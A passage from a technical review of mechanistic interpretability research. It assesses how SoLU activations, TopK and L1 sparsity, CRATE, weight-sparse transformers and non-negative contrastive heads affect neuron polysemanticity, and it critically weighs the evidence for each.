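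With the extra LayerNorm, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the figure for the 50-billion-parameter model was 1.01. Results on seven benchmarks were similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training slowed by less than 1%. Elhage and colleagues did not tune the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance.

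They had added LayerNorm hoping to keep activations at a workable scale and make training easier. SoLU can make activations very small. In a layer of 3,072 neurons where all other inputs are zero, a neuron needs an input of about 8 to output half that value. But LayerNorm also undoes some of the suppression meant to discourage superposition.

To see why, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of the entries of a vector $v$. Leaving out the learned scale and offset, multiplying $v$ by a positive number $\alpha$ has no effect on the result:

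$$\text{LN}(\alpha v) = \frac{\alpha v - \alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} = \text{LN}(v)$$

The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it is a multiplier of this kind and cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\left(\frac{x \odot e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \text{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The model would behave identically if each neuron computed $x_i e^{x_i}$ without reference to the others.

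LayerNorm removes the size advantage that SoLU gives to a feature on a single neuron. When a feature is spread over two of four neurons at a strength of 1, the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0) and SoLU gives (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). At a strength of 4, SoLU gives (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns both outputs into (1, 1, −1, −1), a vector of length 2. A feature on one neuron, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) after SoLU and LayerNorm, which also has length 2.

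The exponential still matters when strong and weak inputs occur on the same token. A strongly active neuron makes the standard deviation large, so the weak activations stay negligible after the division. If no neuron is strongly active, the standard deviation is small and LayerNorm scales the weak activations up. Elhage and colleagues suggest that features aligned with neurons therefore dominate whenever they are present, while features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when the aligned ones are absent.

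They regard the drop in performance, and its recovery once superposition was possible again, as the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis, though circumstantial. The evidence is weaker because LayerNorm was originally meant to fix badly scaled activations. If SoLU alone produced such activations and so made training harder, LayerNorm would have helped with or without superposition.

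### Rating the neurons

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They picked 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. Raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 excerpts containing tokens that strongly activated it, with stronger activations shaded a deeper red. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

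| Model size | Interpretable without SoLU | Interpretable with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The four smaller sizes have 240 neurons of each kind in total, so a difference of 25 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance. At 64 layers, the counts are about 25 and 20 out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes, or that SoLU may affect training differently in very deep models.

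They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. LayerNorm may therefore account for part of the improvement, but how much is very uncertain because the comparison included only 60 neurons from this model.

One of the three raters found about 20% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models, while the other two found about 40% and 60%. When the raters discussed their ratings afterwards, the first seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations. This might mean SoLU improves interpretability more when neurons are judged by a stricter standard, though Elhage and colleagues hesitate to draw this conclusion.

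Another possible explanation is that the raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm but after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones. Suppose that a neuron has an input of 4 for one feature and 3 for another, and that the rest of the layer is equally active in both cases. With GELU, the second response is about 75% of the first, but with SoLU it is about 28%, since $3e^3/4e^4 \approx 0.28$. The neuron would look cleaner to a rater even if training had not made it more specialised. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from this effect.

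The excerpts also left out text that didn't activate the neuron unless it was near a strong activation, so a neuron that responds to only a few kinds of music could look like a detector of music in general.

### What the weak activations contained

To test whether LayerNorm was bringing back hidden features, Elhage and colleagues looked at examples across the range of activations, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated things after it, especially when they were only weakly active. LayerNorm can have this effect because it rescales each token separately, so a neuron's small activation on one token can become larger than its activation on another if the rest of the layer was only weakly active on the first.

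One author studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to left and right when measured after the LayerNorm than before it. The author knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, and the test covered only one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact. Later layers receive the activations from after the LayerNorm, so a description based on activations from before it leaves out signals that the model can use.

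In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method and now considered it a poor guide for designing models with monosemantic neurons. They had hoped the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would be representative of the rest of its range, but further experiments made that seem less likely, "at least once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic". This concern clearly applies to SoLU, which increases the gap between strong and weak activations. A researcher who used the ratings to choose activation functions could end up selecting for neurons whose other meanings are merely hard to see.

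Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, listed a better measure of polysemanticity and a test of the LayerNorm explanation among the open problems in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023). At a hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried to test the LayerNorm explanation on a one-layer SoLU model. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, they looked for neurons whose activations were small before the LayerNorm but had a large effect on the model's predictions, and found no distinct group. They also looked for tokens on which the layer mattered but no single neuron stood out, and LayerNorm did not amplify these more than others.

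These results are only weak evidence against the explanation. The team used a small set of prompts written by ChatGPT and warned that they had not checked their results carefully. Their first test could also miss a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, because each neuron would have little effect on its own.

Some SoLU neurons are polysemantic even in their strongest activations. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that turns a neuron's 20 strongest examples into a diagram of the tokens that activate it. In a six-layer SoLU model, one neuron's diagram had three disconnected parts: a Dutch phrase, variations on the English "a fun, over the top", and a Swedish phrase. LayerNorm cannot explain this neuron, because its unrelated meanings appear in its strong activations.

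Foote and colleagues also tested how well such diagrams predict a neuron's behaviour. They built each diagram from ten examples and used it to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted firings that were real with the share of real firings that were predicted. The average score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last, which they attribute to later neurons responding to more abstract patterns and depending on more context. They did not run the same test on an ordinary model, so we can't tell from these scores whether SoLU made the neurons easier to predict.

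### Whether SoLU was a net gain

Elhage and colleagues call SoLU "a double-edged sword", but on balance they consider it an improvement. Their main reason is that they could quickly understand many neurons in the early MLP layers of SoLU models, after making almost no progress on such neurons in ordinary models. For example, one early neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them fired for the English word. In the middle layers, one neuron seemed to fire on numbers only when they were counts of people.

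For some neurons, they had evidence beyond the strongest examples. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output directly raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token, apart from complications due to LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to fire on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its outgoing weights made random-looking strings of mixed upper- and lower-case letters more likely and common English words less likely. This is good evidence that detecting base64 is part of the neuron's function, although it does not rule out other functions.

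However, SoLU may have made the remaining features harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many of these features are essential to the model's performance, and warn that researchers who look only at SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understand every feature. Korznikov and colleagues cite this masking effect when they contrast SoLU with their own hard limit on active neurons.

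SoLU may also have a drawback that benchmarks do not detect. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. At every layer they tried, the loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GELU layers than the other way round. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much information the layers can carry. However, the later layers could account for part of the asymmetry, because SoLU models were also easier to join to copies of themselves. The models had at most 13 million parameters, so the result may not apply to large ones.

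SoLU probably helped researchers find some features that a person can recognise and check, at least in models of up to 40 layers, but it may have made it harder to account for everything a layer does. The experiments also give little reason to think that SoLU neurons have one meaning across their whole range. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later turned to sparse autoencoders. Transformers that use SoLU are uncommon, according to the 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models*.

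## Language models with few active neurons or few weights

SoLU shrinks weak activations without removing them, so the LayerNorm that follows can scale them up again. A hard limit on the number of active neurons prevents this by setting all the others to exactly zero. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues built a five-layer Sparse Transformer in which at most eight of each layer's 8,192 neurons can fire on any token. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

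### What a strict limit costs

The Sparse Transformer is one of 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained. They combined seven layer widths, from 256 neurons to 16,384, with five limits on active neurons: 8, 16, 32, 64 or none. Wider layers and looser limits both lowered the loss, and a simple formula fits the results well:

$$L \approx 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and $K$ is the number that may fire. Tightening the limit from 64 neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that very sparse models may not have to perform worse. But this compares a strict limit with a looser one, and the disadvantage is larger compared with a dense model, which has no limit. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss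 as the Sparse Transformer, which had eight times as many.

Some of the extra width is also wasted. During training, Korznikov and colleagues kept resetting neurons that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million, so that they might fire more often. Even so, 3.5% of the Sparse Transformer's neurons ended up dead, meaning they almost never fired on new text. In a model with twice the width and the same limit, 22.9% were dead.

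### How well descriptions fit the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 randomly sampled neurons. For each one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and described what activates it. It then used only that description to sort 20 new excerpts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. There were ten of each, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

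| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The confidence intervals only account for uncertainty from sampling neurons. All 35 models used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the scores vary between training runs. The choice of seed probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.2, though.

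The test partly accounts for weak responses. It draws the ten active excerpts at random, with probability proportional to how strongly each one activates the neuron. The cat neuron described earlier also responds weakly to ten unrelated things. If all eleven things were equally common, only about 23% of the active excerpts drawn would be about cats. The description "cats" would then score about 0.62, close to the average for the dense model of equal loss.

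However, missing a single, much weaker second meaning would barely lower the score. If that meaning were as common as the first and a tenth as strong, it would account for one in eleven active excerpts, and missing it would lower the score by less than 0.05. An average score of 0.866 is consistent with many such meanings. If all the errors came from active excerpts that didn't fit the description, these would make up about 27% of active excerpts.

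Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at several levels of activation for 20 randomly chosen neurons, and judged that each neuron responds to one recognisable concept. Some of these concepts still fit when the neuron is only weakly active. One neuron fires on the word "lesson" when a character learns one, and at a tenth of its peak activation it fires on phrases such as "learned that". Other concepts fit less well. Another neuron fires on the colon or dash just before a surprising object, but at a tenth of its peak it also fires on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", where nothing surprising follows.

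There is some evidence that the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserves 95% of that probability, while zeroing only those 11 cuts it to a fifth of its original value. One of the 11 responds to signs that a character is hungry. When Korznikov and colleagues forced its activation to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They also searched for small sets of neurons that preserve the prediction on 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

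They did not look for such circuits in their dense models, and dense models can have small circuits too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control an ordinary model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. The two numbers come from different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much TopK shrinks a circuit.

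### Sparsity or width

Bricken and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training favours polysemantic neurons, but their argument applies only when there are fewer neurons than features. It therefore doesn't conflict with the Sparse Transformer's high score, since simple children's stories may well contain fewer than 8,192 features worth representing with their own neuron in any one layer.

Limiting the number of neurons that fire on each token does not by itself stop a neuron from combining features, because it does not limit how often any one neuron fires. The average neuron fires on about 10 tokens in 10,000, and the "lesson" neuron on about three. The "lesson" neuron could respond to two more equally rare concepts and still fire no more often than average. If it doesn't, that is probably because other neurons were available for those concepts.

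Korznikov and colleagues attribute the higher score to sparsity, because the dense model of equal width scored only 0.667. This comparison shows that width alone is not enough, but not that a strict limit would work in a narrow layer, where it should fail according to the cross-entropy argument. Korznikov and colleagues trained a model that could test this prediction, with 256 neurons per layer and a limit of eight, but they gave no interpretability score for it. They released all 35 models, so the test would be easy to run. For now, the closest evidence is Bricken and colleagues' brief report that neurons were not cleanly interpretable even when only one could fire at a time.

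The results are also hard to generalise because the data is simple. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons in their model specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. A model of general text has to represent far more, and might need much wider layers to give each feature its own neuron.

Mixture-of-experts models could reduce the computation that such width requires. They divide an MLP layer into blocks called experts and run only the few that a router picks for each token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes MoE-X, a model of this kind that also keeps activity sparse within each expert and routes tokens preferentially to the experts with the sparsest activity. On chess and ordinary text, MoE-X performed about as well as dense models and was more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

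Neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts models may also be easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found them significantly less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, although Korznikov and colleagues still describe the active units of mixture-of-experts models as polysemantic.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's middle layer, which has eight times as many neurons. The dense layer imitated it fairly accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

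They then looked at which neurons in the two layers were active together. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activation of every dense neuron over the tokens where the sparse one fired, and scaled these averages to sum to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the reverse calculation, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total. For one dense neuron, the four largest contributions came from sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one that predicts body parts after "own" and another that predicts time expressions after "upon".

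The mixing was also visible in the weights. A dense neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it drew on. Shuffling the neurons reduced the similarity to about 0.15.

Most experiments on superposition use features that the researchers invented, whereas these came from a model trained on real text. But the figure of 150 is less informative than it seems. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons is spread over 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron must be shared by 160 sparse ones on average. The measure also counts coincidences, because up to eight sparse neurons fire on the same token, and a dense neuron that copied only one of them would still appear to depend on the others.

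The same problem affects another of their results. Pairs of sparse neurons that often fire together had more similar sets of dense neurons than pairs that rarely do. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the dense layer merges features that occur together. But two sparse neurons that fire on mostly the same tokens will have similar averages on this measure whether or not the dense layer merges features.

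The dense layer is narrower than the sparse one and has no limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues do not report a dense imitation with 8,192 neurons, so it is unclear how much of the mixing comes from compression and how much from removing the limit.

The experiment doesn't test the cross-entropy argument either, because the dense layer trained only on squared error. In Bricken and colleagues' single-neuron example, squared error gave no advantage to a neuron with two features. In this experiment the neurons became polysemantic anyway, as superposition would predict for a layer with too few neurons, with either loss.

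### L1 penalties and built-in sparse coding

An L1 penalty would be a gentler way to get sparse activity, and researchers have shown that language models can still perform well with one. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds the average absolute activation to the cross-entropy loss and uses ReLU so that activations can be exactly zero. *ProSparse* (2024) raises the penalty gradually during training. Its model performed worse than two models without the penalty after 35 billion tokens, but was comparable after 89 billion.

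Both papers focus on sparsity and performance, and it is hard to find published tests of whether an L1 penalty makes a language model's neurons more interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) says that attempts to build sparsity into networks do not always improve interpretability, but this covers sparse attention, pruning and SoLU as well as L1 penalties, so it is weak evidence about L1 in particular.

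An informal online essay, *Training for Interpretability*, compares several methods on a six-layer model trained on TinyStories. It measures polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over categories of context. An L1 penalty reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, but it lowered polysemanticity by only about 5% and noticeably worsened the model's predictions. Letting only the top 10% of neurons fire lowered polysemanticity by about 30% and worsened predictions much less. A penalty on correlations between neurons raised polysemanticity by about 15%. This can happen because two neurons can be uncorrelated even when each responds to its own mixture of things.

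These results are weak evidence. Each comes from a single training run, and most of the essay's figures are rounded. The model without any penalty had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 19.8, while a smaller dense model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the same kind of stories reached about 4.3. A different tokenizer could explain some of this gap, but the essay's models may also have been poorly trained.

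The essay also tested only mild L1 sparsity. With 60% of neurons active, its L1 model was much less sparse than some ordinary language models. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 82% of MLP activations were zero in the smaller of two squared-ReLU models and 93% in the larger. The essay's author concludes that the L1 penalty reduced neurons' activations without making the neurons more specialised. This would happen if the model compensated for smaller activations with larger outgoing weights.

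CRATE builds an L1 penalty into the architecture instead of the training loss. Yaodong Yu and colleagues designed the original version for images in 2023, and Bai and Ma adapted it to text in 2024. Where an ordinary transformer has an MLP, CRATE runs two steps of a standard sparse coding algorithm. The layer has a dictionary $D$ and looks for non-negative activations $A$ that reconstruct its input $Z$ as $DA$ while keeping the sum of the activations low. It starts from $A_0 = 0$ and computes

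$$A_k = \text{ReLU}\left(A_{k-1} - \eta D^\top (D A_{k-1} - Z) - \eta\lambda\right)$$

The term with $D^\top$ improves the reconstruction, and $\eta\lambda$ is a constant that pushes weak activations to zero. The layer then passes $DA_2$ on.

The resulting pressure toward sparsity is slight. Bai and Ma set both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so each step subtracts 0.01 from every activation. A rough calculation from their starting weights suggests that the rest of the first step typically changes an activation by about 0.14. The training loss has no sparsity term, so training could also enlarge $D$ until the subtraction had little effect.

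Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2-style models on the three versions of the automated interpretability score described earlier. The table shows average scores, with 100 for a perfect correlation:

| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
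| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher in every comparison of models with at least two layers, but lower in every comparison of one-layer models. At 12 layers, its lead was half a point or less on two of the three versions. All the scores were low, so even the better descriptions predicted very little of what the neurons did.

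CRATE also predicted text less well than the GPT-2-style model. With three layers, its loss was 3.46, compared with 3.11 for the GPT-2-style model. Bai and Ma doubt that worse prediction explains CRATE's higher interpretability scores, because an earlier checkpoint of CRATE had a higher loss but was less interpretable.

Sparser activity doesn't explain CRATE's higher interpretability scores either, because the CRATE activations that Bai and Ma scored were denser than those of GPT-2's MLP neurons. They consider this comparison of density unfair, because CRATE's activations are its full representation, while GPT-2 adds its MLP output to a residual stream that is not sparse at all. But the interpretability scores compare the same two sets of activations, so their densities are the relevant ones here.

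### Cutting connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead, in models they trained on Python code. To see whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Disabling only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model was relying on them.

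A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. Most of the evidence about individual neurons comes from three tasks that Gao and colleagues chose because they seemed simple and studied by hand for about a day each. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

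These two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The others could serve unrelated purposes, so Gao and colleagues checked how the circuit's units behave across the full range of training text. They found that some but not all were monosemantic. The example they show is an output of an attention layer, not an MLP neuron. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, and they acknowledge picking it because it was unusually clean.

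Harder tasks had messier circuits. Concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might solve this problem, or that a small amount of superposition may always be useful. They did not score a random sample of neurons and say only that randomly selected units seem "somewhat interpretable".

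Some units carry information in how strongly they activate, not only in when they are active. One circuit uses the strength of a single unit's activation to represent how deeply a list is nested, and computes it by averaging over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. This happened in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions like this are better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the examples that activate a unit most.

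Gao and colleagues also found that sparse weights and sparse activity interact. Making the weights sparser on its own made activity in the residual stream more concentrated. A mild limit on activations helped, but a strict one gave a worse trade-off between performance and circuit size. The result for strict limits contrasts with the Sparse Transformer, where only about one neuron in 1,000 can fire, although the two projects measured interpretability differently.

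The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and because many neurons stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two. Changing a single unit in the sparse model could shift the dense model's output, for example towards a different closing quotation mark, but they describe these results as preliminary.

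### Single weights

If each neuron has only a few connections, it may be possible to explain each one separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current token is *import* or *from*.

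To test a function, they switched the weight back on only in the places it identified. This had to restore at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight, while switching the weight on everywhere else could restore at most 25%. The function also had to apply to no more than half of the text. They tested each function on one new sample of text and then, more strictly, on ten:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
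|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

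Part of the gap may arise because each weight matters less in a dense model. The work is spread across far more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure reliably. This can't be the whole explanation, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same order among weights with effects of similar size. Their functions also cover only the current token and its neighbours, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a whole passage would fail the test even if its role were simple.

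A neuron with interpretable weights is not necessarily monosemantic. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mostly on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers. "Numbers" still seems a fair description of the neuron, much as "dog heads" was for the InceptionV1 neuron that combines left- and right-facing heads.

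A neuron in the sparse story model is harder to classify. It responds to verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted", and its weights fall into five groups. Some groups activate it for these verbs, others suppress it for verbs of thought or a modal verb, and the rest respond to punctuation or particular tokens. The suppressing weights make the neuron more specific, but the weights for punctuation and particular tokens could either help it detect speech or give it additional meanings. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method can't distinguish these possibilities, because it identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

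## Image networks trained with contrastive objectives

Most experiments on contrastive training use images. The usual baseline is SimCLR, which trains a backbone network together with a small projection head and applies InfoNCE only to the head's outputs.

Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and inspected the outputs of its projection head. Almost every output was nonzero on every test image. The images with the highest values on a given output often came from unrelated classes, such as deer and aeroplanes. Both results are expected from a loss that does not change when the same rotation is applied to every image's output vector.

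Cui and colleagues measured class consistency rates of exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 and exactly 1% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). These rates equal the class frequencies, as they must when every output counts as active on every image.

Their entropy measure is better because it accounts for activation strength. It divides each output's total absolute activation among the classes and computes the entropy of the shares. The average on ImageNet-100 was 4.59, and the maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61, so a typical output is about equally strong for every class. But the measure still doesn't distinguish positive from negative activations, so an output that was strongly positive for half the classes and equally negative for the rest would also reach the maximum.

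### Neurons inside CLIP

CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. Each MLP neuron in its image encoder has its own nonlinearity, so the rotation argument does not apply, and contrastive training could in principle have left these neurons interpretable.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that neurons in CLIP, which is trained with a contrastive objective, are typically polysemantic. The researchers traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through the later attention layers. This effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the space that CLIP shares between images and text approximated it well. They then broke these directions down into short lists of text descriptions. Although each neuron affected few images, it typically corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated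 ones such as ships and cars. These secondary meanings influence how CLIP classifies images, and Gandelsman and colleagues could mass-produce pictures that it misclassified by generating images that contained concepts wrongly associated with another class.

A large human study allows a rough comparison with networks trained in other ways. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested units from nine vision networks, two of them CLIP models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that weakly activate it, then judged which of two new images activates it more. With photographs as the examples, they were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

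The CLIP models were trained on 400 million images and the matching classifiers on about one million, so the study can't separate the effect of the contrastive objective from that of the data. It found no sign of a large benefit from either. The later layers of the CLIP models were clearly easier to interpret than the early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel think the larger dataset might explain this.

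Participants could score 80% even if most units had more than one meaning. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the nine examples will probably include both, so a participant shown a car can still choose correctly. The two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the units that people had found easy at first were not reliably the ones they still understood.

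They also checked whether units that fire more sparsely are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. This is evidence against using sparse firing as a proxy for interpretability, but none of the nine networks had a sparsity penalty, so we can infer little from it about what a penalty would do.

### Adding a ReLU to the outputs

Wang and colleagues' non-negative version of SimCLR adds a ReLU at the end of the projection head, so that no output can be negative, and leaves the loss and all the settings unchanged. With this change, about 90% of the outputs were exactly zero on a typical image, and the highest-scoring images for an output mostly belonged to the same class. The pictures that show this most clearly cover only the outputs with the highest average activation. The analysis also leaves out dead outputs, which never activate on the test images and in one case made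 up 86 of the 512 outputs.

In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with the spectral contrastive loss, the ReLU made 69.65% of outputs zero, while an L1 penalty made only 0.03% zero. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%, whereas the ReLU raised it to 88.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty because, without a ReLU, an output is zero only if a weighted sum cancels exactly. A value the penalty shrank to 0.001 would still count as nonzero. Wang and colleagues also report only one penalty strength.

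To see whether the outputs carry separate information, they used a measure called SEPIN:

$$\text{SEPIN@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I\left(x;\, f_i(x) \mid f_{\neq i}(x)\right)$$

Each term is the information that output $i$ gives about the image $x$ beyond what all the other outputs already give. In practice, they estimate it by removing the output and measuring how much worse the remaining ones do at picking out the match. The sum runs over the $k$ outputs with the highest values. On ImageNet-100, with all values multiplied by 100, the results were:

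| Outputs included | SimCLR | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The average over all outputs barely changes with the ReLU. If that average covers all 2,048 outputs, the top 100 account for about 39% of the total with the ReLU and 7% without it, and the remaining outputs carry less separate information on average (0.31 with the ReLU, 0.46 without). The ReLU has concentrated this information in a small group of outputs without increasing the total.

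Wang and colleagues also found that a linear classifier trained on only the 512 outputs with the highest average activation was as accurate as one trained on all 2,048 (68.9%). With 512 outputs chosen at random, accuracy fell to 64.3%. For ordinary SimCLR, the choice of outputs made almost no difference.

SEPIN also doesn't measure whether an output is meaningful. An output that responds to both cats and cars would score well if no other output gave the same information. Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes that vary in a few known factors. They used the mutual information gap, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if each factor has one output that tracks it much better than any other output does. The ReLU raised the gap from 0.037 to 0.065, which still leaves the factors almost completely mixed. Wang and colleagues point out that SimCLR's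 usual ways of altering images may not suit such shapes.

The ReLU did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet-100. A linear classifier reached 69.4% with the ReLU and 68.7% without it, and after fine-tuning the figures were 79.2% and 77.3%. But these results come from the backbone, while every result about sparsity, consistency and SEPIN comes from the head. The head's outputs were about as accurate as SimCLR's on the two CIFAR datasets, so the interpretable layer has some use. However, Wang and colleagues examined units in the last layer of the head, which people usually discard. Their experiments do not show whether the neurons in the backbone became less polysemantic.

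### How pure the outputs are

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a class consistency rate of 12.3% for such a network on ImageNet-100. On average, nearly nine in ten of the images that activated an output were therefore from outside its most common class. This result doesn't support their description of each output as active almost only on images from one class. Cui and colleagues measured a rate of 14.9% in their own training run.

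This is partly because an output that fires on 10% of images cannot be pure when each class makes up only 1% of them. On CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10% of images, so such an output could be pure, but average purity was still only 54%.

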